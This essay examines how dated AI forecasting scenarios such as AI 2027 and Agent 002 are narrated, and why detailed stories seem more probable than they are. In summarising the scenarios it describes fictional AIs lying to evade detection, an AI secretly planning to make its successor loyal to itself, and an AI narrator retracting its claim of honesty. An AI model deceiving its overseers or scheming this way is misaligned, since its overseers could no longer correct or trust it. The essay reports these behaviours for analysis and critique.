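# Narrators and framing devices in dated AI scenarios since 2025

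## Dated AI scenarios and how they are told

A dated AI scenario is a story about the future development of artificial intelligence that gives dates for its events and that its writers present as a serious possibility. It specifies what happens in which month, at which company, and what follows, whereas an essay might argue more generally that AI will transform the economy or slip out of human control. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group around the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and moves by seasons, then by months, to October 2027, when a fictional company called OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using an AI that seems to be working against it.

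Since 2025, writers have told dated AI scenarios in four main ways: through an omniscient narrator, through a historian looking back from a later date, through an AI that speaks for itself, and with more than one ending. The choice might give readers quite different ideas of how firm the forecast is, even when the events are the same.

### From a workshop exercise to a genre

The form took shape in the summer of 2021, when AI Impacts, which studies the long-run development of AI, held a two-day online workshop for writing "plausible future histories". Kokotajlo (2021) set out the instructions in *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*: participants were to write a short history of the coming years, let others attack its implausible parts, and revise it. That August he posted his own workshop vignette, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which went year by year from 2022 to 2026. He noted that earlier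 stories of AI disaster by the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave no dates, durations or numbers. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) then made the exercise ongoing, partly to check whether abstract views about AI have any believable concrete version. *AI 2027* was a much larger project that drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and it cited the 2021 post as evidence of its authors' record. Around the same time, the Polish economist Jakub Growiec published two stories of human extinction, *The Best of All Possible Worlds* (Growiec, 2025) in February and *Agent 002* (Growiec, 2025) in July. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, worked on a set of scenarios for policymakers from August 2024 to April 2025. The form reached finance in February 2026 with CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), an invented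 investment memo about an economy that AI has wrecked. Fortune (2026) reported that the memo had "gripped Wall Street". In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which tells a policy plan as a story.

### Forecasts, planning sets and fiction

A story has to place an event at a particular time, whereas a probability forecast spreads the chances over many years. A forecast of when companies will build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can), can be summarized by its mode, the single most likely year, or its median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo and his colleagues write both stories and forecasts, and AI Futures Project published new timeline estimates in April and August 2026, separately from its scenarios. In a note they added to *AI 2027* in November 2025,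 they explained that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

The story doesn't give a spread of possibilities, but it does explain how events on one date lead to those on the next. Critics can also check its predictions, and in February 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. Grades for individual events don't show how probable the whole path is, and the narrator gives no probability for it.

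Planners in governments and companies write several scenarios side by side and ask which policies would hold up across them. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how different disciplines think about the future, recommends that such a set cover the full range of what could happen, including improbable cases. The Centre for Future Generations applied this approach to AI in *The future of AI*. According to its account of the method, the team listed 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest.

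The team discarded a scenario in which powerful AI models circulate freely and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did not think this scenario unlikely, but it thought misuse more relevant to policy. A scenario's inclusion in a planning set is therefore little evidence of its probability. Kokotajlo used a nearly opposite test in 2021. He looked for one trajectory, as realistic as he could make it, and kept it because he knew of no equally detailed alternative that was clearly more plausible. The Centre's scenarios are also dated, running season by season from mid-2025, but the team selected them for their relevance to policy.

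Dated scenarios are harder to separate from science fiction. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* lists mainstream entertainment separately from vignettes, which their writers keep revising in response to complaints about realism. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo justified the separation by saying that most authors know how their story will end and arrange events to get there, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to make a point. So he wrote a history of 2022, then one of 2023 that took the first as given, and continued year by year.

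Later writers have kept to that rule unevenly. The *AI 2027* team wrote forwards, period by period, and say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They then added a second ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. The 2021 workshop did not require literary merit, but the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the *AI 2027* team's material in an engaging style. *AI 2040* is further from the rule, since it describes what its team thinks should happen. That brings it close to what planners call backcasting, which Townend and colleagues describe as taking a desired outcome and working out what would have to happen to reach it.

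Readers decide for themselves whether a scenario is fiction. CitriniResearch insisted that its memo was not "AI doomer fan-fiction", but Fortune called it financial fiction. In his preface to *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, Growiec argued that people who classify human extinction as science fiction regain their peace of mind but make a potentially fatal mistake.

### The choices every writer makes

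The most basic choice is the narrator, the voice that tells the story, as distinct from its authors. The two are easy to tell apart in *Agent 002*, where an economist writes in the voice of a commercial AI product. They are easy to confuse in the Citrini memo, because the narrator says "we" and uses the firm's own name. That narrator recalls a January 2027 memo in which the firm recognized the market's complacency, but no such memo existed when CitriniResearch published the piece in February 2026.

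Narrators also differ in vantage point, the moment from which they speak. They may speak during the events or after them, and the tense usually matches. The narrator of *AI 2027* uses the present tense throughout, as if watching the events. The Citrini narrator writes on 30 June 2028 and mostly uses the past tense, keeping the present largely for how things stand on that date, such as what AI agents can do. Some texts mix the two vantage points. The entry for 2024 in *What 2026 looks like* is in the present tense, but its narrator recalls that AI persuasion was "historically" first good for vaccination campaigns in 2022.

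The narrators also differ in how much they know. The narrator of *AI 2027* reports what Chinese leaders privately weigh as they consider stealing an American model. The Citrini narrator has to learn things from other people, such as a procurement manager or a friend who lost her job at Salesforce and now drives for Uber. Growiec's AI can access its own thoughts but suspects that it is locked out of some of them.

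The writer also decides how many endings to provide and what framing text to put around the story. Framing text tells readers how to take the story, and includes the title, preface, disclaimers, footnotes, charts and later corrections. The Centre for Future Generations prints a list of assumptions before each scenario. *AI 2027* has a preface, scores of notes, and boxes that readers can open to see the authors' reasoning. *What 2026 looks like* includes framing text within the story. Midway through its account of 2024, Kokotajlo adds a bracketed correction, prompted by his colleague Katja Grace, conceding that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media.

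Material that looks like framing can also be part of the fiction. CitriniResearch invented the Bloomberg headlines in its memo, though their dates and percentages make them look like evidence. It also invented everything else in the memo that happens after February 2026.

### Four ways of telling

An omniscient chronicler is a narrator outside the story who knows everything, including what happens in secret meetings and what AIs aim to do. The narrator of *AI 2027* states that "Agent-4, like all its predecessors, is misaligned," meaning that it has not taken on the goals its makers intended, though nobody at OpenBrain has established this at that point.

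A future historian is a narrator at a later date who describes the forecast events as having already happened. The tone is like that of the Citrini narrator, who says of software companies that rushed to adopt the AI that threatened them, "This sounds obvious in hindsight, but it really wasn't at the time".

An AI narrator is an AI character who tells the story in the first person. In Growiec's *Agent 002*, the narrator introduces itself as helpful, honest and free of desires, then begins the next chapter with "Disregard everything I've said so far." *Stories*, another writer's collection on the forum LessWrong, also uses the device, in a category called "AI autofiction" for pieces that describe the world as future AIs might see it.

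A branching scenario splits at a stated point into two or more continuations, and the shared part before the split is called the trunk. In one scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, the trunk ends as a leading company stakes everything on an enormous training run. In Ending A, the new system "delivers only modest gains", while Ending B opens with "FrontierAI's gamble pays off."

A branching story can easily use any of the voices. *AI 2027* and the Centre's set both combine an all-knowing narrator with a split ending. The main works of 2025 and 2026 compare as follows.

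| Work | Published | Narrator | Vantage point | Endings | Authors' own label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | All-knowing voice | Alongside events, from mid-2025 | Two: "race" and "slowdown" | "best guess", with the goal of "predictive accuracy" |
| *The future of AI* | 2025 (content closed in April) | All-knowing voice | Alongside events, from mid-2025 | Ten: two for each of five scenarios | "plausible trajectories", "not predictive" |
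| *Agent 002* | 23 July 2025 | An AI agent, as "I" | Amid events, after its launch in December 2028 | One | "story" |
| *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* | 22 February 2026 | The firm's analysts, as "we" | 30 June 2028, looking back | One | "a scenario, not a prediction"; "thought exercise" |
| *AI 2040* | 9 July 2026 | Voice outside the story | Alongside events | One recommended course, "Plan A" | "a recommendation, not a prediction" |

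In *AI 2040*, governments manage to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The title therefore doesn't mean that the group behind both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* has moved its forecast back by thirteen years, although the matching titles could suggest this. Scott Alexander called the plan a wish list when he introduced it to his readers in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

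### The narrator's confidence and the author's

The way a scenario is told affects three things, whatever events it describes. The first is apparent certainty, or how sure the text makes its forecast seem, which can be high or low regardless of the probability the authors assign. The second is uptake, or what readers believe, remember or do afterwards. The third is how much room the device leaves an author to show doubt, whether by giving a range of dates, following a rival path or letting the narrator admit ignorance. These don't always go together. For example, a footnote with a wide range of dates gives the author plenty of room to show doubt, but it may have no effect on uptake if few people read footnotes.

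All three questions depend on separating the narrator's confidence from the author's. The two differ because of how these stories are written. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo finished 2022, then treated it as settled in order to write 2023, and continued this way year by year. Each year remained a guess to him, but the narrator reports it as fact. The entry for 2026, for example, begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." In the preface, Kokotajlo wrote that he fully expected the real world to diverge quickly from his trajectory, and admitted that he found some passages implausible but kept them because he could think of nothing better.

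The gap between the narrator's certainty and the authors' is as wide in *AI 2027*. During 2027, the narrator has AIs go from mostly doing the job of a research engineer to outdoing all humans at all tasks. In a box beside the story, the authors call this pace roughly their median guess and add that it could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Later, once the AIs in the story surpass the best humans in most fields, the authors compare forecasting to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Alexander subtitled *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

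The scenario's narrator sounds surer than its writers were, and they had a reason for this. The scenario argues that an abstract claim that a very intelligent system would somehow find a way to win would have thrown away much of the project's value, because having to be specific taught the writers things that general discussion had not. This is a fair defence of the method as a way for writers to learn, but a weaker defence of what reaches readers, since anyone who never opens the box gets only the narrator's account. That account also leaves out that each further dated event makes the whole path less probable, even while it makes the story easier to picture.

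## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

The conjunction rule, one of the simplest laws of probability, explains why a story loses probability with each event its writer adds, whoever narrates it. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Two events together can't be more likely than either one, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which each one happens. This holds whether or not the events are connected. Someone who thinks a company has a 30 per cent chance of building a certain AI in 2027 can't consistently think there is a 40 per cent chance that the company builds it that year and China steals it.

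A date is an extra condition too. The claim that AI will leave most people at a leading AI company with nothing useful to contribute is more likely to be true than the claim that this will happen in June 2027, as it does in *AI 2027*. A LessWrong post, *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, called the scene fairly plausible, but its author "would place it decades later".

### How the probabilities multiply

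The probability of a story with n steps is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps).

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. With twelve steps at 90 per cent each, it is about 28 per cent. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step must have a probability of about 93 per cent.

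The events in a good scenario aren't independent, since each helps to cause the next. The calculation allows for this because the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But it is easy to set these probabilities too low. Someone who judges the tenth step from today's position may forget that the first nine would have changed the world in ways that make the tenth much more likely. Small errors of this kind compound. Raising the probability of each of the ten steps from 80 to 90 per cent raises the probability of the whole story from 11 to 35 per cent.

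The 11 per cent also applies only to that exact path. Other paths may lead to the same ending, for instance if the theft of a model happens in a different month or never happens. Five mutually exclusive paths with a 10 per cent chance each would give their common ending a 50 per cent chance. The conjunction rule is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt that something like the ending will happen than to doubt the story as told.

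### Experiments on added detail

People often judge a detailed account more probable than a bare one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known problem, 142 undergraduates read about Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then judged whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, but 85 per cent chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people replace the question of probability with the easier question of how well the description fits. When they left out the personality sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost no one made the error.

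Causes have a similar effect to personality, and scenarios depend on them more. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second. In another version the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., which removed the link between age and illness, and the error rate fell to 29 per cent. In a problem about a man under police investigation, students ranked it likelier that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police than that he had killed an employee at all. The researchers found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted, which are qualities that scenario writers look for in a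 cause.

The experiments most similar to dated scenarios used forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of events in 1983. In July they asked similar questions of 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group saw only the outcome, and another saw the same outcome with a possible cause.

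| Who judged | Outcome alone | Estimate | Outcome with a cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two powers completely suspend relations | 0.47% |
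| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

The forecasters judged the invasion and the diplomatic break together to be more than three times as likely as their colleagues judged the break alone. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that limits the effect of a few very high answers.

No forecaster contradicted himself, since each saw only one version. The mention of Poland may have reminded one group of a route to a break that the other had overlooked. If so, the people with the bare question guessed too low, and the added detail helped the other group. Still, the two sets of answers can't both be right, and a reader of a scenario is in the position of the group that saw the cause. Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that they designed their problems to bring out the error, so the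 results don't show how common it is in ordinary life.

They gave a further reason to distrust scenarios as a way of estimating probability. A success reached through a series of likely steps is easy to tell as a story. A failure may be just as probable, but it can happen in many ways, each unlikely, and no single one makes a convincing plot. In a story about AI, a research programme can move smoothly from one breakthrough to the next, with no mention of the delays that could come from anywhere.

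### Experiments on imagining

Some studies asked people to imagine an event instead of varying its description. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked undergraduates to imagine Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and the victory they imagined came to seem more likely to them. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and thought that explaining it made it seem more likely by creating causal connections. Carroll suggested that making the event easier to imagine might be enough.

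Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. In both cases, imagining the event made participants believe more strongly that it could happen to them, and it also influenced how they later responded to requests. Readers of a dated scenario probably follow the causes and picture the scenes at the same time, so we can't tell from these experiments which would matter more.

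Consultants recommend that clients imagine a wide range of futures to cure overconfidence. The political scientist Philip Tetlock had political experts do this for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, and the economist Bryan Caplan described the results on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. Every outcome had come to seem more likely to the experts, including ones that never happened, and their forecasts became less accurate.

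Tetlock argued that vivid, specific contingencies made it hard to keep other possibilities in mind. An expert might picture Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario and Alberta moving closer to the United States, and find each stage plausible. Foxes, his term for experts who are open-minded rather than attached to one theory, usually forecast better, but they made the largest errors in this exercise when the question fell within their own speciality. If the result carries over to AI, a scenario might mislead well-informed, open-minded readers more than stubborn ones, though the experts were asked to think through several scenarios and didn't read a finished one.

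### How well the findings have held up

The Linda problem has drawn the most criticism. One objection is that people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist." Jason Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, gives two replies. Most bank tellers probably aren't active feminists, so even on this reading the shorter statement should rank higher. And when separate groups each saw only one of the two statements, which removed the contrast, they still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable.

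The wording of a question also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks. In response, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25 per cent did so. A scenario might therefore mislead less if its writers asked readers to picture 100 possible futures and said how many follow the story, but the experiment used a survey question, not a narrative.

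Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) examined this effect of counting in an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers who disagree design together. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, from 2021, with a mixed outcome. The replication supported the Linda effect and found no evidence for the objection about ambiguous wording, but a second profile, of a man called James, produced no effect. It used personality sketches, so it didn't test the forecasts made in Istanbul. Several other teams in the 1970s and early 1980s reported that imagining or explaining an event makes it seem likelier, so this finding has broader support than Carroll's study alone.

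Tetlock's result should be weighed against a later forecasting tournament, whose organizers trained some participants in scenario development for less than an hour a year. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that the training covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, and taught people to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100 per cent. Collins counts the tournament's training, which also included a version on probabilistic reasoning, as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their decisions. Tetlock's experts had not kept their totals to 100 per cent, so the problem may be thinking up scenarios without checking that the probabilities add up. A published story gives its readers no such check unless its authors include one.

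### What detail is good for

An improbable story can still be the best available, as Kokotajlo argued for *What 2026 looks like*. A path with an 11 per cent chance may be more likely than any other told in equal detail. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability. They also argued that a good forecast balances how likely it is to be right against how informative it is. A forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation is less likely to be right than one of 3 to 12 per cent, but it may be more useful.

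A writer who chooses the most likely event at each step can still miss the most likely story. Suppose event X has a 60 per cent chance and event Y a 40 per cent chance. The most likely event after X has a 30 per cent chance, while the most likely event after Y has a 90 per cent chance. The writer would choose X and end up with a story that has an 18 per cent chance, although the story through Y has a 36 per cent chance.

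The other defence is that detail lets critics find mistakes. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’* goes through the scenario by date, and some of its complaints could not have been made about a vaguer text. In late July 2027, for example, the narrator mentions polished video games that took only a month to make, although the AI that makes them possible came out less than a month earlier. The post also objects that OpenBrain's algorithmic progress becomes 50 per cent faster in early 2026 without much explanation of why the gain isn't 10 per cent, and argues that the events of June 2027 would require a much larger jump in productivity beforehand.

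These objections are specific enough for the authors to answer or correct. The post's author found most scenes to be sober extensions of the ones before, and placed the real leaps at three or four points where new technology enters the story. That is more useful than a general complaint that the scenario moves too fast. But a detail that helps a critic may also persuade a less careful reader. Tversky and Kahneman compared the political analyst who adds plausible causes to a lawyer who fills in an unknown motive. Adding such details makes the case more coherent but can only make it less probable.

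### The likeliest year and the middle year

Choosing a year is a simpler version of choosing which path to tell. A forecaster might, for example, assign the following probabilities to when an event will happen.

| Year | Probability | Total by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| Later | 42%, spread over many years | 100% |

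The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent. Both are correct summaries of the same belief. If the forecaster sets a story in 2027, she has chosen the most likely year, but she still thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the event won't happen then. She also thinks a date after 2030 is twice as likely as 2027. Readers who see only the story can easily mistake 2027 for her median.

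Forecasts of AI are often lopsided, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but very much later. Max Harms applied this point to whole stories in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He noted that in forecasts on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold, the most likely date was around the end of 2027 but the median was 2031. He also criticized the method of imagining the most plausible next event, step by step, because he thought it produces the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take because the plan leaves out whatever might go wrong.

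Harms listed some things that could go wrong, including tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a war over Taiwan, and the discovery that an important chief executive is a criminal. Each is too unlikely to belong in the most plausible story, but some such surprise is almost certain, and surprises can slow AI development more than they can speed it up. Adding a few would have made *AI 2027* more realistic overall but less realistic in its details. Harms concluded that the story in which humans lose control at the end of 2027 is more likely than any other single story, while the median story runs to about 2030 or 2031. He predicted that the scenario would look too fast in hindsight because it had left out some unlikely event that happened.

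Such a complaint would be partly unfair, since a modal story isn't meant to include every delay. Authors can reduce the confusion by stating their median, as the *AI 2027* team did in a later note, but a reader who has pictured 2027 in detail may still think of it as the expected year.

### The missing variable

The experiments varied how much detail people received, whether it included a cause, and whether they had to imagine or explain an event, but they did not vary the narrator. The forecasters in Istanbul judged a one-sentence description without an all-knowing voice, a historian in 2040 or an AI that says "I". The research therefore gives reason to expect a problem in all four ways of telling a scenario, but it doesn't show which makes it worse. It is also unclear whether the effect grows over a story of many thousands of words or wears off as readers notice how many things would have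 to happen. A narrator who looks back on the events might add a further effect, since studies of hindsight examine how people judge outcomes they believe have already happened.

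## The narrator who knows everything

Nobody in those experiments heard a story from a narrator, so the effect of an omniscient narrator on a forecast has to be inferred from the texts. *AI 2027* is a good place to start because its authors have described how they wrote it, and critics have attacked both its voice and its predictions. Its narrator has no name, takes no part in events and never explains how it learned of them.

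### Dates, secrets and round numbers

Each chapter of *AI 2027* has a date and a title, and the title often gives away the outcome. Before the narrator describes the theft of OpenBrain's new model, readers know from the heading "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2" that it succeeds. The present tense adds to the effect, because newspaper headlines use it to report events that have happened, whereas a forecaster would normally write that China might steal the model.

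The chapters of *AI 2027* cover several months each in 2025 and 2026, then one month each from January 2027. The dates therefore become more precise as the forecast becomes weaker. In a box at the end of the chapter on late 2026, the AI Futures Project calls its forecast up to then "substantially more grounded than what follows", because it mostly extends existing trends. The chapters switch to single months because the story packs more events into each month as AIs speed up research. But a reader who takes precise dates as a sign of knowledge will think the later chapters are the firmer ones.

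The narrator describes events as they happen but also knows what comes next. In mid-2026 it mentions that cooperation between Chinese AI companies "will escalate over the course of a year". In July 2027 OpenBrain's American rivals ask for regulation to slow it down, "but are too late", which someone living through that month could only guess.

The narrator also knows what people say and think in private. When the American cabinet discusses Agent-2, someone suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, colleagues think this is premature, and a staffer drafts a memo of options for the President. In a later crisis, the company's chief executive "feigns neutrality". The narrator corrects people's stated reasons too. When OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, the narrator puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks and adds in brackets that the company really wants to use the model for its own research.

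The narrator's knowledge of the AIs grows as the story goes on. In April 2027 the narrator, like OpenBrain's safety team, can't tell whether Agent-3 is caught in fewer lies because it has become more honest or because "it's gotten better at lying". By September the narrator reports that Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks, regards everything else as an annoying constraint, and plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The opening caveat, "At the risk of anthropomorphizing", applies to describing an AI as having likes and casts no doubt on the plan. The narrator also calls Agent-4 misaligned "like all its predecessors", although AI 2027's own commentary, in a box beside the story, describes Agent-2 as "mostly aligned".

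The narrator of *AI 2027* gives exact figures throughout. In 2026 the stock market rises by 30 per cent and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In July 2027, 25 per cent of the public approve of OpenBrain, 60 per cent disapprove and 15 per cent are unsure. The team published research behind some of the numbers, such as those for computing power, but the poll is invented, and the narrator states both in the same way. Some of the round numbers are also imprecise. The narrator says that OpenBrain will soon be able to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP (a measure of the arithmetic used in training), a thousand times more than GPT-4. The same paragraph puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes the ratio 500.

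On the website, a panel beside the story updates its figures as the reader scrolls. In the print edition, the AI Futures Project instead put a small chart in the margin of each chapter to give a sense of the state of the world at that date. Both resemble the dashboards companies use to track things they can measure, but every figure for a future date is a guess. One chart of how OpenBrain uses its computing power labels the 2024 figures an estimate and the 2027 figures a projection, while a block of "key metrics" for 2026 gives OpenBrain's revenue as $35 billion without any such label.

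### Where the hedges stop

AI 2027 does use an authorial "we" early on. Its chapter on late 2025 explains that "to avoid singling out any one existing company" it will describe a fictional one, and adds, "We imagine the others to be 3–9 months behind OpenBrain." The Chinese company, DeepCent, is introduced in the same way. After that chapter, the narration doesn't use this "we" again until the story splits in October 2027.

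AI 2027 presents some events twice, as fact in the narration and as conjecture in the boxes. In the narration, an AI that monitors network traffic notices a suspicious transfer early one morning in February 2027, and the company's leaders tell the White House. In the box below, AI 2027 says "We imagine the theft" and describes a way it could work, with an insider's credentials and about 25 servers each leaking about 4 per cent of the model. Readers who skip the box see the theft only as fact.

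The remark in *AI 2027* that rivals are three to nine months behind is a forecast, though it looks like part of a courtesy to real companies, and much of the plot depends on it. If one American company has a clear lead, it can keep its best models secret, and a single committee can decide what happens to them. In his essay for MIRI, Max Harms objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were much closer together than that, and that their rivalry was a large part of what the story needed to explain. *AI 2027* hedges the assumption with "we imagine", but only once, in brackets, almost two years before the events that rely on it.

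The narrator also hedges about whether OpenBrain's methods work, saying that training will "hopefully" make Agent-1 helpful, harmless and honest. AI 2027 explains in a box that a company can write down rules for a model and train it on them, but can't check whether the model has absorbed them. The narrator never says that the events themselves will "hopefully" or "probably" happen.

### How the writing produced the voice

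Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the story by repeatedly asking themselves "what would happen next", according to the print edition. Kokotajlo described the process to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The team started at the end of 2024 and worked forwards. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they would stop writing to run war games, in which people play governments and companies and respond to one another's moves, and use the results as inspiration.

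In one game, players told their AIs to build reliable lie detectors. The detectors made a treaty between the United States and China easier to enforce, because each side could question the other's leaders every day. They also let the president test his own officials for loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The team considered turning one of its games directly into the scenario but wrote the story from scratch. They had a draft ready for comments by the end of December 2024, and Scott Alexander rewrote it several times over the next few months.

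As with *What 2026 looks like*, writing forwards helps to explain why the narrator sounds so sure. Asking "what would happen next" assumes that everything earlier in the story has already happened, and the finished sentences leave out that assumption.

Some answers were little more than placeholders. An early draft had California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI developers, become law. When it didn't, the team switched to a future with no meaningful regulation. The published story also has JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo told Sun that the team had asked people in Washington, that nobody knew, and that "we just picked the best guess and ran with that". He warned against reading too much into it. Someone who reads only the story can't tell that the team cared far less about this prediction than about its prediction of when AIs will outdo human programmers.

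Alexander's part is harder to separate. The AI 2027 site says that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours", but doesn't specify which parts those are. Harms enjoyed the dramatic language and guessed that Alexander wrote it. Alexander may have written the passage in which people wonder how big AI will be ("Bigger than smartphones? Bigger than fire?") or the three-word paragraph that reveals Agent-4's exposure, "It gets caught." Kokotajlo says the rewriting made the story more engaging, while its content remained the team's best guess. That is a good answer to anyone who suspects that the team changed its forecast to improve the plot. But the telling also affects how certain a forecast seems, and a witty narrator with good timing rarely expresses doubt.

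### The objection that the form makes the future look inevitable

Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Saffron Huang, who researches AI's effects on society at Anthropic, argued online that trying to predict AI accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Jessica Dai discussed this objection with her in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang thought that the authors' forecasting credentials, together with a very specific story, would give people who had thought little about AI the illusion that its events were "basically inevitable". She wanted forecasts to show readers where they could intervene. A friend who worked in AI safety had told her that the scenario was depressing.

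Huang also complained that it was hard to tie particular events to particular pieces of research, which a critical reader needs to do to see which claims are well supported. Dai said that reading it was like watching a film. It also reminded her of school debates, where each team linked well-researched steps into a chain that ended in human extinction, even though passing or rejecting one law would not kill everyone.

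Huang also thought the narrator made people too simple. She said, admitting to a little exaggeration, that the United States, China, the President, OpenBrain's chief executive and the public each act as a coherent unit. Companies in the story replace workers once the AIs are good enough, but in reality managers would have to decide to do it. At the end, a committee votes six to four, so two people changing their minds would decide whether humanity survives.

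Kokotajlo replied to Huang online, and she relayed his answers to Dai. He didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that the scenario had that much influence. He said the team would publish recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. He also thought there were "no adults in the room", so it was better to start a broad public conversation than to rely on a few powerful people. Huang suspected that he underrated his influence and asked why the team hadn't waited to release everything together. The recommendations came out in *AI 2040*, fifteen months after the scenario.

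The story supports part of the objection, because it contains plenty of human decisions. Chinese leaders debate whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for something better, the President chooses added security requirements over nationalization, and OpenBrain's safety team asks for Agent-4 to be taken out of use. Only the tech industry and the intelligence agencies call AGI inevitable, and the narrator comments that Congress "isn't buying it". So Huang's description of the story as a train that simply moves forward is too strong.

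Dai remarked that AI 2027 has "hidden decision points", and the narrator does pass most of them quickly. In August 2027 China has reasons to want an arms control treaty, "but overtures to U.S. diplomats lead nowhere". That half-sentence rules out a possible way to end the race. The narrator knows the President's private worries about AI, yet doesn't mention who turned the Chinese down or why, and never describes what would have happened if someone had said yes. AI 2027 follows the alternative to only one decision, the October vote, in a second ending. Dai and Huang would have preferred something like a choose-your-own-adventure book, in which readers could see how each decision changed what followed. Dai did find the story more useful than a prediction market, which gives the odds of an outcome but not the events that lead to it.

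The worry about a self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't depend on the omniscient voice, since an ordinary report could have the same effect. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry kept him up at night a bit. He feared that AI companies would quote the scenario to investors, or use its Chinese rival as an excuse for cutting corners on safety. He answered that they would find another excuse if *AI 2027* didn't exist, and that staying quiet would be like refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver accelerated. He and Huang disagree mainly about how frightened readers will react. He hopes they will steer away from the dangers, while she expects many to panic or lose heart.

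### False certainty and a smooth story

According to jasmi.news, the blogger titotal argued that *AI 2027* created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors in the model behind it. Whether the team's calculations are wrong is a matter for forecasters, but titotal also claims that the story hides how weak they are, which would be a problem even if the calculations were reasonable.

When Sun asked about the illusion of certainty, Kokotajlo agreed that a sequence of events becomes less likely with each event added, and said that the probability of "literally this scenario" was extremely small. He expected broad similarities between the story and what happens. He thought most readers understood this, and that the real solution was more scenarios, so that people would see a tree of possible futures. The team held a contest to encourage them, but only about 15 people entered, and he thought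 most of the entries were poor.

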